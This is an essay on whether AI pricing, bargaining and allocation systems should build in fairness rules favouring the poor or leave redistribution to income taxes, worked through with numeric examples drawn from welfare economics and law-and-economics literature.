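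The second welfare theorem alone therefore cannot justify leaving distributive fairness to institutions. Real taxes cause some waste, as does a fairness rule that gives the apartment to Ben, and the theorem provides no way to compare the two. Defenders of the institutional design need a further argument that taxes waste less, and economists have developed one that takes the waste from taxes into account.

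### How writers on AI use the theorems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present the welfare theorems as results about alignment. In a perfect market, people who pursue their own interests jointly maximise a measure of social welfare, but that measure gives less weight to people who start with less. In the food and fuel example, suppose a planner measures each person's welfare by the logarithm of their utility, so that gains count more for people who have less. The planner would choose the market outcome without a transfer only if Ana's welfare counted 7/3 times as much as Ben's. After the $4 transfer, the planner would choose the market outcome if their welfare counted equally.

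An AI system that allocates goods by willingness to pay therefore isn't neutral about distribution. This supports the built-in design if nobody will change what people start with. If the state will, the weights on people's welfare improve without any change to the AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the theorems mainly as a benchmark. They argue that developers can rarely specify everything they want from an AI system, and that systems should learn to fill the gaps from law and culture, as people do with incomplete contracts.

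Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what the first theorem requires when AI systems act with some autonomy. Perrier calls a system a tool if technology fixes what it does, and a delegate if it chooses on someone's behalf. The ordinary theorem holds if all AI systems are tools, people's rights are fixed, and buyers can verify what they are getting. A bargaining agent is a delegate, so either its objective must match its principal's welfare or something must correct for the difference. Perrier also shows that if the agent's valuation of a purchase never differs from the principal's by more than $10, the principal loses at most $20. A fairness rule built into the agent would deliberately make their valuations differ.

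A companion paper by Perrier (2026) lists seven conditions that the standard proof of the second theorem needs in an economy with very capable AI. Several matter even if only people's welfare counts.

| Condition | What it requires | Does it matter if only people's welfare counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Supporting prices exist for the chosen allocation | Yes |
| Settled status | The state has a fixed rule for whose welfare counts | Very little |
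| Protected rights | The law secures rights that money cannot replace | Yes |
| Stable AI preferences | If a system's preferences vary with context, a fixed rule picks which ones count | No |
| No manipulation | Nobody changes people's preferences between the transfer and the trade without paying for it or facing rules | Yes |
| Governed self-modification | Rules or prices cover systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves | Very little |
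| Verification | The state can tell whether the intended allocation came about | Yes |

For ordinary buyers, the convexity condition is less demanding than it seems. Perrier proves that lumpy individual choices, such as renting a whole apartment or none, can average out in a very large population. This averaging doesn't solve the problem for a single developer whose training costs are large compared with its market.

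Manipulation can undo the benefit of a transfer after the state has paid it. Suppose Ben receives his $4, and a shopping assistant funded by food sellers then persuades him to spend his $10 on 8 units of food and 2 of fuel. His utility is 4 by his original preferences, so he has lost half of what the transfer gained him. Perrier suggests taxes, liability or regulation as remedies. A ban on manipulation, like a requirement of honesty, is compatible with either design.

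Verification is harder to separate from the choice of design, because leaving fairness to institutions relies on the state knowing who has what. If Ana's AI agents can disguise her income well enough, the state can't tax it. An AI enforcing a fairness rule based on income would have the same problem, and a private developer has no power to demand her records.

The other conditions matter if some AI systems have welfare of their own. If such a system made a million copies of itself, for instance, the state would have to decide whether it owed a million transfers. Perrier takes no position on whether any AI system has welfare.

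### Agents that bargain for everyone

Some writers hope that AI will make real markets much more like the ones in the theorems. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that suited both, and the government would not need to decide how much pollution to allow. Bargaining among thousands of people is usually far too expensive for this. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates constantly for them. A delivery truck's agent would pay a street's residents a small fee for the truck's fumes, or choose another route if the fee was too high.

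Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, keeps a large role for the state, which would define and enforce basic rights, run courts and ban catastrophic risks outright. In this ambitious version of the institutional design, the state also decides what everyone starts with.

Wealth would still shape the results. Suppose cutting through a residential street saves a trucking company $5. Ana and her neighbours value keeping the truck out at $8 in total. Ben and his neighbours suffer just as much from the fumes but have less money, so they value it at $2. If residents own the right to clean air, Ana's neighbours refuse the truck, and Ben's accept it for something between $2 and $5. If the company owns the right to drive through, Ana's neighbours pay it to stay away, and Ben's can't afford to. Either way, the fumes end up on Ben's street, and the initial right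 determines only whether his neighbours are paid for them.

Krier accepts this point. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, and calls the initial allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He adds that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, so the initial allocation can also affect where the trucks go. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have agents negotiate with equal votes instead of money.

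A supporter of the institutional design could reply that Ben's neighbours would rather have $4 than clean air, and that banning the deal would leave them poorer. That is a good reason not to ban it. But it also means that the fairness of the whole system depends on the money and rights people have before the agents negotiate.

Krier suggests public agents for people who can't afford their own, vouchers for agents, or a basic allowance of computing power. These would help with unequal bargaining skill, which affected prices in Project Deal. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to hold down the price of agents, since software is cheap to copy, but they warn that the price could rise with the stakes if more computing power makes an agent perform better. But even with equally good agents, Ben would have less to offer than Ana.

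Easier bargaining may also be less efficient than Krier hopes. Shahidi and colleagues note that price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet made search easy, though many economists had expected them to disappear. They treat the overall effect of AI agents on welfare as an open empirical question. Agents can also make negotiation faster without making people honest. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. To deter residents from demanding absurd sums, Krier proposes pooling their private minimum prices into a single offer, so that anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal. This reduces the temptation to exaggerate but doesn't remove it for someone whose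 answer might raise the group's price.

Krier's proposal allows one kind of transfer that is close to lump-sum. When the state creates a new right, such as a claim to payment for fumes, it can give every resident an equal share. Nobody can get a bigger share by working less, so the transfer doesn't discourage work, and poorer people gain more relative to what they have. But the transfer is limited to what the new rights are worth, and the state can make it only once for each right. If the state kept reassigning rights to whoever was currently poor, it would create an implicit tax, as income-based discounts do.

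## Why redistributing through prices and allocations costs more than taxing income

The strongest economic argument for the institutional design holds even though income taxes discourage work. A rule that favours people on low incomes discourages work too, because anyone who earns more loses the advantage. If a rule and a tax move the same amount between the same income levels, they discourage work equally. But the rule also gives apartments or appointments to people who value them less. Legal scholars call this the double-distortion argument because the rule distorts both work and allocation, while the tax distorts only work.

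### The offsetting tax

Suppose a town has many people like Ana, who earns $90,000 and values an apartment at $3,000, and just as many like Ben, who earns $25,000 and values one at $1,200. There are apartments for only half of them. People can move between the two income levels by changing their job or hours, and they then value an apartment as others at their new level do.

A fairness rule gives every apartment to a low earner. Low earners gain $1,200 worth of housing and high earners gain nothing, so a low earner who becomes a high earner loses $1,200. That loss is an implicit tax on top of the ordinary income tax.

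Now suppose the apartments go to the high earners instead. The state raises the tax on a $90,000 income by $3,000, which cancels out what an apartment is worth to a high earner, and pays $1,200 to everyone who earns $25,000. Everyone is exactly as well off as under the fairness rule. A low earner who moves up to $90,000 still gives up a benefit worth $1,200, so nobody has a reason to change how much they work. But the state collects $3,000 and pays out $1,200 for each apartment, so it has $1,800 left over per apartment.

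| | High earner's gain | Low earner's gain | Cost of moving up | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule gives low earners the apartments | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |
| High earners get them, with the offsetting tax | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| The same, with the $1,800 split equally | $900 | $2,100 | $1,200 | $0 |
| High earners get them and pay low earners $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

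Splitting the $1,800 equally makes both groups better off without changing the reward for earning more. The $2,000 payment that Ana might have made to Ben discourages work slightly less than the fairness rule does.

The same calculation works for any rule that depends on income. Suppose a person with income z gets a benefit worth b(z) under the rule and would get one worth e(z) under an efficient allocation. The state switches to the efficient allocation and raises the tax at each income by e(z) − b(z). Everyone then has the same total of after-tax income and benefit as before at every income they might choose. The extra revenue equals the surplus lost under the rule.

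The same holds when there are too few apartments for every pair. Suppose 1,000 people live at each income level and the town has only 100 apartments, which the fairness rule gives to low earners by lottery. Each low earner has a 10 percent chance of a $1,200 benefit, which is worth $120 on average. If the town instead rents the apartments to the highest bidders, it raises $300,000. It can pay every low earner $120 and have $180,000 left. The 100 people who would have won the lottery are worse off, which is harder to accept if the system would have chosen them for their need rather than at random.

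Prices work similarly. The earlier pricing system charges high earners $110 and low earners $90 for a service that costs $100. A high earner who values it at $105 goes without, which loses $5 of surplus. A low earner who values it at $92 buys it, which loses $8. If everyone paid $100 and the tax office transferred the $10 from high earners to low earners, neither loss would occur.

### From taxes on yachts to rules of law

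Economists first developed this argument about taxes on goods. In *The Design of Tax Structure*, Atkinson and Stiglitz (1976) proved that a government gains nothing by taxing luxuries more heavily than necessities if it can set the income tax freely and people with the same money to spend want the same goods, however much they work. Under those conditions, the government learns nothing about people's earning power from their yacht purchases that it couldn't learn from their incomes. A tax on yachts then discourages work as an income tax does, and it also makes people buy fewer yachts than they would like.

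Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, extended the reasoning to public programmes whose benefits depend on income. Many economists had recommended giving extra weight to benefits for poorer people when choosing among programmes. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed that in their model, even a government that cares much more about the poor should choose the programme with the largest total net benefit and use taxes to adjust how the gains are distributed.

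In one of Hylland and Zeckhauser's examples, two programmes have about the same total benefit, but one mainly helps the rich and the other mainly helps the poor. Each reaches a random half of the people at every income level. They would choose the programme for the rich, because richer people cope better with not knowing whether they will get anything, and then compensate the poor through the tax system.

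Shavell (1981), in *A Note on Efficiency vs. Distributional Equity in Legal Rulemaking*, applied the idea to law. He argued that courts discourage work when they favour people with low incomes, much as a generous guaranteed minimum income does. Many legal scholars still treated the choice between taxes and legal rules as an empirical question to settle case by case, since both cause some waste.

Kaplow and Shavell's *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (1994) argues that the same amount of redistribution discourages work equally whether it happens through legal rules or income tax. Suppose high earners pay 30 percent of their income in tax and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1 percent to the poor. They lose 31 cents of each extra dollar. A 31 percent tax with an efficient legal rule would take the same 31 cents but avoid the additional losses caused by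 the inefficient rule.

Their main example concerns accidents. If everyone pays for the harm they cause, accidents cost each person an average of $1,000 a year, including the cost of taking care. A court could redistribute by charging rich defendants more than the harm and poor ones less, but the rich would then take too much care and the poor too little. In the example, this rule lowers costs by $500 for someone with no income and raises them by $1,000 for someone who earns $100,000, with the change rising steadily in between. If incomes are spread evenly over that range, the average person loses $250. The state could instead have everyone pay for the harm they cause, tax the richest person $1,000 more, pay the poorest $500 more, and adjust taxes in between to match. Everyone would be as well off as under the court's redistribution, and the state would have an extra $250 per person.

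Kaplow and Shavell also ranked three ways of taking money from yacht owners. Making them pay excessive damages leads them to spend too much on safety and discourages both yachting and work. A tax on yachts discourages only yachting and work, and an income tax discourages only work. An AI allocation rule that favours low earners is most like the excessive damages, because it interferes directly with who gets what. A discount for low earners is more like the tax on yachts, because people can still decide whether to buy at the price they face.

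### What the argument assumes

The case for taxing income instead applies only to rules that redistribute by income. If a low earner gets an apartment because she uses a wheelchair and the building has a lift, replacing that allocation with cash for all low earners won't make up for what she loses. More generally, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* that intervening in markets can help even alongside the best income tax when people differ in ways that income doesn't reveal.

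People at the same income also have to value the good similarly however much they work. Suppose the town is allocating childcare places instead of apartments. A place is worth $1,200 to Ben, who works full time for low pay. If Ana cut her hours until she earned the same as Ben, she would be at home most of the day and a place would be worth only $300 to her. Under a rule that gives places to low earners, she gains $300 by cutting her hours. If the state pays low earners $1,200 in cash instead, she gains $1,200. The rule therefore discourages work less than the cash payment does, which may justify some misallocation.

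Kaplow and Shavell accept this exception, which favours subsidies for things people use when they work and taxes on things they use in their free time, whoever buys them. They point out that it has little to do with helping the poor. A developer relying on it would need to know how each good affects people's decisions about work, which is much harder to find out than whether Ben is poor.

The government must also actually change the tax schedule, because otherwise people like Ben just lose $1,200.

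Avraham, Fortus and Logue (2004), in *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules and Tax Rules in Income Redistribution*, object that even a willing government would need a huge amount of information to make the change. People with the same income differ in how careful they are and how easily they can earn more. A single tax schedule would therefore leave some of them worse off than the old rule did, and a separate schedule for each person would be impossible to administer. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone can gain, but a weaker one to preferring taxes, because a fairness rule also treats people with the same income unequally, as when Ben uses ten discounted services and his neighbour uses two. Avraham and colleagues generally prefer taxes as the main way to reduce income inequality, partly because legal rules reach only the people they cover.

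*When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* (Goldin and Liscow, 2026) adds tax evasion to the list of exceptions. Suppose Ana hides half her income from the tax office but has to show all of it to a landlord to get a lease. A rule based on what the landlord sees could reach income that a tax would miss. But if the rule favored applicants with low incomes, she would have a reason to hide income from the landlord too.

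### Whether people notice

The remaining assumption is that people respond to an implicit tax as they would to an ordinary one. *Behavioral Economics Analysis of Redistributive Legal Rules* (Jolls, 1998) gives two reasons to doubt this.

One is optimism. Suppose a legal rule exposes high earners to a 2 percent chance of paying an extra $500,000 in damages. This costs them $10,000 on average, but most people think they are less likely than others to cause an accident or be sued. They may therefore treat the rule as costing less than $10,000, in which case it would discourage work less than a $10,000 tax would.

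The other reason is that people keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of spending. Jolls cites an experiment in which 88 percent of people who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way to a play would still buy a $10 ticket, but only 46 percent would buy another if they had lost the ticket. Both losses were worth $10, but people seemed to count the lost ticket as spending on entertainment. They may likewise see tax as a deduction from their pay and a higher price as ordinary spending, even when both result from earning more.

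The difference could be large. *Tax Salience* (Craig and Sher 2026) models people who notice only part of a tax and work as if the rest didn't exist. Ben's ten discounts raised his marginal tax rate from 25 to 55 percent. If he notices only half of the increase, he behaves as if the rate were 40 percent. If his earnings also rise by 0.25 percent for every 1 percent increase in what he thinks he keeps of an extra dollar, the discounts reduce his earnings by about 5 percent. The reduction would be about 12 percent if he noticed the full increase.

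This doesn't justify the apartment rule, however. Even if nobody noticed the rule, it would waste $1,800 to deliver $1,200 to a low earner. A tax-funded payment would do worse only if it wasted more than $1.50 for every dollar delivered. But if high earners valued the apartment at $1,300, the rule would waste only $100, and a tax that wasted more than about 8 cents per dollar delivered would do worse. So the objection is strongest when high and low earners value the good almost equally and people don't notice the rule.

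Kaplow and Shavell had already argued that people would notice if legal rules moved a lot of money, and that there was no strong reason to expect them to underestimate the amount. Jolls's evidence on optimism is a reasonable answer to the second point for accidents, but it applies much less to rent or electricity bills, which arrive every month. Jolls also concedes that the mental-accounting effect might weaken if a rule depended directly on income, appeared on people's pay documents or became widespread. Fairness rules in AI pricing systems would often depend directly on income, and their supporters want them to be widespread.

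Inattention also harms the people who fail to notice. *Optimal tax salience* (2015) points out that hidden taxes lead people to misallocate their spending. In Craig and Sher's model, people work more than they would if they understood how much they kept. But the model also partly supports the objection. Hiding a little of a fully visible tax makes everyone better off, because each person loses almost nothing from a small mistake and everyone shares the extra revenue. If the government sets the best rate for each level of visibility, making taxes more visible always reduces equality.

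But a government that wanted to exploit inattention could do so without giving apartments to people who value them less. In Craig and Sher's example, it relies more on a consumption tax, which people may notice less than an income tax. Their model is therefore a stronger argument for less visible taxes than for fairness rules in AI systems. It also leaves open whether a government should hide taxes at all, since Craig and Sher treat honesty as a goal that competes with equality and efficiency. Jolls likewise asks whether it is proper for a government to rely on its citizens' mistakes.

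AI assistants could make the mistakes rarer, though this is only a prediction. Suppose Ben asks an assistant whether to take extra shifts that pay $1,000. An assistant with access to his bills could add up the tax and the ten lost discounts and tell him that he would keep $450. Few people would do that sum themselves. Craig and Sher suggest that misunderstandings persist partly because tax systems are complex and keep changing. Software can handle that complexity much more easily than people can. If many people used such assistants, hidden charges would discourage work almost as much as visible taxes, which would strengthen the case for the institutional design.

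This won't happen if Ben doesn't ask, or if the assistant doesn't know how each firm's discount depends on his income, which a firm may treat as a trade secret. Even if he sees both figures, he may feel differently about losing a discount than about paying a tax. But both designs require honesty, which is hard to reconcile with a fairness rule that works well only while customers' assistants can't work out what it does.

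### From legal rules to AI systems

The analogy with legal rules is closest when AI systems apply income-based prices or priorities to many people, and in some ways the argument is stronger there than it was for courts. A redistributive liability rule affects the few people who end up in lawsuits, while a pricing system can charge millions of customers according to income every day. People can anticipate those charges and adjust their work and purchases.

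Redistributing through many systems adds another cost, because the systems can work against each other. Weisbach (2024) argues that if legal rules may redistribute, they may favour the rich as well as the poor. As control of the legal system changes hands, the distributive effects of opposing rules cancel out, but their efficiency costs add up. With AI, opposing rules could operate at the same time. Suppose one firm's system moves $50 from high earners to low earners and wastes $5, while another firm's system moves $50 back by rewarding big spenders, wasting another $5. Together they waste $10 and leave the distribution unchanged.

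The double-distortion argument is much weaker against a bargaining agent that concedes more to poorer people, because changing the price alone doesn't change who gets the good. Such concessions discourage work, as a tax would, but they misallocate goods only if they prevent worthwhile deals or lead Ana to avoid low-income sellers.

A more basic difference is that Kaplow and Shavell consider a government that can change both the legal rule and the tax schedule, while a private developer can change only the rule. No legislature is waiting to adjust taxes when the developer updates its model. If the developer removes a fairness rule, it can't send Ben $1,200. So the argument is good advice for a government deciding what to require of AI systems, but it doesn't show that a developer should leave out a fairness rule when taxes will stay as they are.

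Hylland and Zeckhauser recognised this limit. Their result assumes that society makes "one grand decision" about taxes and programmes together. If the two decisions were completely independent, they wrote, a group with distributional goals should pursue those goals in both areas. A public housing office may be in this position, since a city can often decide who gets an apartment but not how much income tax people pay.

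The double-distortion argument also assumes that a system without a fairness rule would act efficiently. If a landlord's system keeps apartments empty to hold up the rent, removing its discount for low earners might not free any surplus for the state to redistribute. The argument therefore supports systems that act efficiently more directly than it supports systems that only serve their users.

Finally, a tax authority can offset only the effects it knows about. Kaplow and Shavell recommend judging legal rules mainly by their efficiency but still want analysts to study who gains and loses, because those who set taxes need that information. Legislators can see when courts start to redistribute because legal rules are public, but an AI developer can change how a pricing system treats low earners overnight without telling anyone. A government that wanted to rely on the institutional design would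 therefore have good reason to require firms to report how their systems' prices and allocations vary with income.

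## When the allocation itself should favour the worse off

The case for redistributing only through the income tax rests on treating income as the best evidence of who is badly off. But two people with the same income can be in very different positions, and an allocation rule that responds to the difference can favour the worse-off person in a way the tax cannot.

### Differences the tax office cannot see

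Suppose two households each earn $25,000 a year. One runs medical equipment for a chronic illness and uses 600 units of electricity a month, while the other uses 200. A unit costs 20 cents to supply, and each household uses 4 more units for every cent the price falls.

If the state cuts the price by 1 cent and funds this with an equal charge on both households, about $2 a month moves from the healthy household to the ill one. The households also use more electricity, and the extra is worth 4 cents less to them than it costs, so 4 cents is wasted. If the state cuts the price by 10 cents, the healthy household loses $22, the ill one gains $18, and $4 is wasted. A subsidy ten times as large wastes a hundred times as much, so a small subsidy wastes almost nothing.

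Sanchirico (1997), in *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity*, built a general argument on this pattern. An efficient rule maximises surplus, so a small departure from it loses almost no surplus compared with the amount it redistributes. If people's behaviour under a rule is any guide to how well off they are, some departure from efficiency is therefore worthwhile even alongside the best possible income tax.

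Sanchirico changed one assumption in Kaplow and Shavell's model of accidents, letting people differ in how easily they could avoid causing harm. Courts should then set damages below the harm if better-off people tend to be careful, and above it if they tend to be careless. This adjustment applies to everyone who causes an accident, and Sanchirico agreed that courts should not vary damages with a person's income. An AI pricing system based on his argument would therefore offer the same subsidised electricity to every household, whatever its income, rather than discounts only for low earners.

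In their reply, *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) accepted the logic but thought it had little to do with poverty. They imagined equally rich yacht owners, some of whom are clumsy and therefore worse off, since they also stain their rugs and back their cars into lampposts. Sanchirico's argument implies that damages should be lower to help the clumsy owners, even if the yachts hit the boats of poor fishermen, because the state can compensate the fishermen through the income tax. Sanchirico had suggested that people with high earning power would also be better at avoiding accidents. Kaplow and Shavell found the opposite at least as plausible, since an hour spent being careful costs a $400-an-hour lawyer 20 times as much as a $20-an-hour worker.

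Their practical objection is harder to answer. The right adjustment depends on how skill at avoiding accidents varies with earning power, and nobody can observe either. A court that guesses could easily adjust in the wrong direction. If the state can observe a disadvantage, such as blindness, it should directly help the people who have it. In the electricity example, a payment to anyone with a doctor's certificate would transfer the same money without the waste. Sanchirico's argument therefore matters most for needs that the state cannot cheaply verify but that show up in what people buy.

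For such needs, Doligalski and colleagues offer more guidance on which way to adjust. They prove that an income tax is enough if three conditions hold: people's tastes don't affect how much they value an extra dollar, society's welfare weights don't depend on tastes, and tastes are unrelated to earning power. Healthcare violates the first condition. A poor person who is ill has to cut other spending to pay for treatment, so an extra dollar helps her more than it helps a healthy person with the same income. In their model, the state should subsidise small amounts of such a good for everyone and tax large amounts, which only people with earnings can afford. This policy doesn't require measuring a hidden correlation, but the model is very simple, with one group that can work and another that can't earn anything.

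They also find that a government that cares strongly about the gap between high and low earners should not vary the good's price with income. It should redistribute as much through the income tax as work incentives allow, so it cannot further penalise earning more by charging higher earners more for the good. Income-based prices are optimal only for a government that cares less about that gap.

### Giving poorer people the right

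A rule can also favour a poorer group without distorting behaviour. *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap* (Liscow 2014) describes a factory with rich owners that pollutes the air of poor residents. The law could make the factory pay for all the harm or only for harm caused by negligence. Under Liscow's assumptions, the factory pollutes the same amount either way, so the choice only determines who bears the cost of the remaining pollution. Making the factory pay for all the harm moves money to the residents without discouraging them from working, because a resident who gets a raise keeps the same claim. Krier's idea of giving residents a right to payment for a truck's fumes works similarly.

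Liscow gives six conditions that make such rules more attractive. The two groups must differ in income, and people must not be able to join the favoured group easily, for example by moving next to the factory to collect compensation. The money should arrive quickly while behaviour adjusts slowly. It should also stay with its intended recipients, which it won't if landlords raise rents by the same amount. Bargaining should be easy, so that the parties can trade a right that goes to whoever values it less. Finally, society must care more about helping the poor than about treating people with equal incomes alike, since poor people who live far from the factory get nothing.

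If a rule does waste something, Liscow compares the waste with that of a tax. Charles Ballard and colleagues estimated in 1985 that raising another dollar through US taxes wasted between 17 and 56 cents. Liscow takes roughly the middle of that range and suggests using a legal rule if it wastes less than about a third of what it redistributes. The apartment rule wastes $1,800 to deliver $1,200, so it fails that test by a wide margin. Even a less wasteful rule could fail if it carried an implicit tax.

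Usher (2011), in *Why the Legal System is Not Necessarily Less Efficient*, compares laws with taxes by how much the rich lose for each dollar the poor gain. Suppose a city replaces a parking system that costs everyone $10 with one that costs poor people $5 and rich people $25. The poor gain $5 and the rich lose $15, or $3 for each dollar the poor gain. In Usher's model, redistributing a little more through a tax at rate t costs the rich 1/(1 − 2t) dollars for each dollar the poor gain, which is $1.67 at a 20 percent rate, $3 at one third and $5 at 40 percent. Once the tax rate passes one third, redistributing more through taxes therefore costs the rich more per dollar than the parking change does.

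Usher accepts that the double-distortion argument rules out income-based parking fines. He applies the comparison instead to laws that transfer a fixed amount or reassign property, such as land reform. But his model holds people's earnings fixed and counts only the cost of hiding income from the tax office, whereas a fixed charge on everyone who is rich gives people a reason to earn less. His argument is therefore safest for property rights that people keep regardless of how much they earn, which is also where Liscow's argument works best.

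### Four buyers and two fans

Most AI allocators hand out goods rather than permanent legal rights. Suppose a city has two fans to allocate during a heatwave, and four people each want one. We measure each person's need in units of welfare. An extra dollar is worth 1 unit to a rich person and 4 to a poor person, so the highest bid in dollars is equal to a rich person's need but only a quarter of a poor person's.

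| Buyer | Need | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 20 | $20 |
| Rich, low need | 10 | $10 |
| Poor, high need | 20 | $5 |
| Poor, low need | 10 | $2.50 |

A market sells the fans to the two rich people and meets needs of 30. If the city gives the fans to the two people with high need, it meets needs of 40.

That comparison leaves out the money the buyers pay. At a price of $5, the rich buyers get 30 units from the fans and pay $10, which leaves them 20 units better off. If the $10 goes to the poor, it adds 40 units, for a total of 60. If it goes to a rich seller, it adds only 10, for a total of 30.

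| Allocation | Need met | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $5, money to a rich seller | 30 | 30 |
| Sale at $5, equal shares of the money for all four | 30 | 45 |
| Sale at $5, money to the two poor people | 30 | 60 |
| Free fans by lottery | 30 on average | 30 on average |
| Free fans by need, no resale | 40 | 40 |
| Free fans by need, one resale at $7.50 | 30 | 52.5 |

The market does better than allocation by need if more than a third of the money from sales reaches the poor. A city that sells the fans and spends the money on cash relief could therefore do more good than one that ranks people by need. But ranking by need is better if the money goes to a company's owners or into a general budget that does little for the poor.

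The last row shows what happens if the city allows resale. The poor person with high need sells her fan to the rich person with low need for $7.50. The money is worth 30 units to her, while the fan was worth 20. Both gain, but the fan no longer goes to someone who badly needs it. To justify banning the sale, the city would need a reason to care about who has the fan beyond what the two of them want.

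### When rationing works better than prices

A city often can't tell who has the greatest need. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, compared two rules that don't require it to know. One sells the good at the price that clears the market, and the other gives everyone an equal share. Equal shares don't reflect differences in need. When the good is sold, who gets it depends on both need and wealth.

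In Weitzman's model, where need is unrelated to income, equal shares match the good to need better than prices do if income accounts for more than half of the variation in what people buy at the market price. If it accounts for less than half, prices do better. Equal shares are therefore better when 2V is less than T, where V is the variance of purchases among people with the same income and T is the variance among everyone. If V is 4 and T is 10, for example, the city should give everyone an equal share. An AI system with good sales records could estimate both numbers.

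Weitzman deliberately measured only how well the good reached people who needed it. He warned that what happened to the revenue might matter most, since it could help flood victims or end up with an oil billionaire. He also held the supply fixed. If a higher price would bring 20 more fans to the city by the next morning, rationing the first two at a low price could leave more people without a fan.

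In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) consider the allocation of money as well as the good. A regulator controls one market and wants to maximise the total welfare of buyers and sellers. The regulator knows how valuations vary across the population but not any individual's valuation. Nobody has to trade, and the scheme has to pay for itself.

If one side of the market is poorer on average, the regulator should charge buyers more than it pays sellers and give the difference to the poorer side in equal lump sums. The regulator needs a way to identify who belongs to that side. Otherwise, as Dworczak and colleagues point out in a 2018 draft, people will enter the market just to claim the payment.

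If some sellers need money much more than others, it may be better to raise the price above the market level and ration the right to sell. People willing to sell for very little are often those who most need money, so a higher price directs money to them. The draft cites Iran's legal kidney market, where the government sets a minimum price partly because donors tend to be poor.

Such a price control is wasteful, however. Suppose each potential seller values the good at a dollar more than the last, starting just above $0. At a price of $10, ten people sell and gain about $5 each, or $50 in total. At $12, twelve people want to sell. If the regulator picks ten of them at random, they gain about $6 each, or $60 in total. The regulator has paid $20 more, but the sellers are only $10 better off, because some of the new sellers value the good more than the people they replaced. Dworczak and colleagues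 therefore show that rationing can be worthwhile only if a dollar is worth more than twice as much to the sellers willing to accept the lowest price as to the average seller. Even then, it helps mainly when few people trade and the budget isn't too tight.

Buyers are harder to help this way because the poorest often don't buy. The draft concluded that a regulator should never ration buyers if it can make lump-sum payments, though the published supplement extends the factor-of-two reasoning to buyers. In the fan example, a dollar is worth 4 units to a poor buyer and 2.5 on average, a ratio of 1.6, which is below two. Selling the fans and sharing the money equally yields a total of 45, against 30 for a free lottery.

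### Goods that should not follow money

Some people would object to selling certain goods even if the poor got all the money. The economist James Tobin called this view specific egalitarianism in 1970. It holds that society should distribute particular goods more equally than people's ability to pay for them. According to Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality: The Legacy of James Tobin*, Tobin wanted both means-tested cash transfers to reduce poverty and an equal, non-market distribution of essential goods.

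Votes are the clearest case. If Ben would sell his vote for $50 and Ana would pay $200, both would gain from the sale. But the winner of the election governs everyone else too. A large enough market in votes would let rich people choose the government, and paying Ben would not compensate the others for that.

The argument is less straightforward for healthcare. A poor person might prefer $5,000 in cash to a $5,000 treatment, and refusing her the choice overrides her judgement about her own life. Weitzman acknowledged that special treatment for such goods violates consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the best judges of what they want. One answer is that other citizens care whether she gets treatment, and may pay for a hospital but not for her rent. Another is that a desperate person may accept an offer she would refuse if she had enough to live on. Neither answer applies well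 to fans, so a ban on reselling them looks fussy.

Even when money plays no part in allocating donor organs, deciding who should receive them is hard. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three principles that institutions use to allocate organs, homelessness services and other scarce goods: help whoever is worst off now, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever will gain most.

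| Patient | Years without it | Years with it | Principle that selects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | Greatest need |
| B | 5 | 9 | Best outcome |
| C | 3 | 8 | Greatest gain |

Choosing C adds the most years of life, but transplant systems often put the sickest patients first. Das explains that people would otherwise fear that society could abandon them, which would harm social cohesion. An AI system can't derive the right principle from the medical data. Wealth can also influence the allocation indirectly. Das recalls a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on economic status when judging patients' social worth. A model trained on such decisions could learn to favour wealthier patients even if its data included no bids.

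### Allocating for a city and selling for a shop

The case for favouring the worse off is strongest for an AI system that works for a public body. A city housing office has a fixed number of apartments, can't rewrite the income tax and may have no way to pass rental income on to poor applicants. Officials should decide whether to prioritise need, outcome or gain, and the system can then estimate where each applicant stands on that criterion. It should measure need as directly as possible, for example by the risk of becoming homeless, to avoid creating an implicit tax. Das warns that such predictions are often poor, particularly for groups that have rarely received help before, so the system shouldn't treat small differences in a score as real.

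Applicants' other options matter too. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2024) models a public programme that competes with a private market. The market limits how much the programme can redistribute but also strengthens the case for allocating some goods outside it. A small, plain public apartment attracts few people like Ana, who can rent something better, so those who apply are more likely to need it. A housing office could rely on this self-selection instead of asking its AI system to work out everyone's finances.

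An AI system that sells for a firm is less able to help, because it controls only one seller's prices and normally passes the revenue to the owners. According to *Price gouging* (2025), high prices can do distributive harm when demand and supply respond little to price, the price is far above the seller's costs, and poor buyers struggle to pay while sellers who don't need the money make windfall profits. Examples are hand sanitiser in a pandemic and sandbags in a flood. In most markets, prices eventually settle close to costs, so there is little windfall to redistribute.

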